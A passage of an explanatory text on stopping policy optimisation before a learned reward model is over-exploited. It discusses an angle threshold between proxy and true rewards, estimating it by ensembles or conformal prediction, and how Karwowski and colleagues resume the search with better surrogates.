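If the true angle is larger than the *t* the user supplies, the policy may be as bad as one trained without the rule. If *t* is larger than necessary, the rule is still safe but gives up more reward. MOPO's guarantee for learned simulators likewise depends on an error estimate that is never below the true error.

One could estimate *t* from an ensemble of reward models by measuring the angle between each model's direction and the average direction, then taking the largest. But if five models share an error, they could all be within 5 degrees of their average and 40 degrees from the true reward, and the rule would stop the optimiser far too late.

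A better source is past tasks where the true reward is available. Suppose someone has measured the angle on 19 such tasks, and the new task is of the same kind. The new angle then has only a 5% chance of being the largest of the 20, so the largest past angle bounds it 95% of the time. This is conformal prediction applied to the reward function as a whole. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the trade-off between refusing to act on uncertain predictions, which is safe but useless, and maximising the expected result, which risks very bad outcomes. With this bound, a single past task with a large angle would make the rule stop early on every new task.

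This bound has one advantage over error estimates for individual candidates, which can fail on the ones an optimiser selects. It uses the angle between two fixed reward functions, which stays the same whichever policy the search returns. But measuring that angle requires true rewards across all states and actions, including those for which the surrogate had no data.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe how to continue after the rule stops a search. For example, if *t* is 30 degrees and the next step has a *p* of 70 degrees, the rule stops the search, but the step would be safe if *t* were 20 degrees or less. The user could collect more judgements, train a better surrogate with a smaller *t*, and continue from the same policy. They prove that if this process can make *t* as small as needed, the search ends at the best policy under the true reward.
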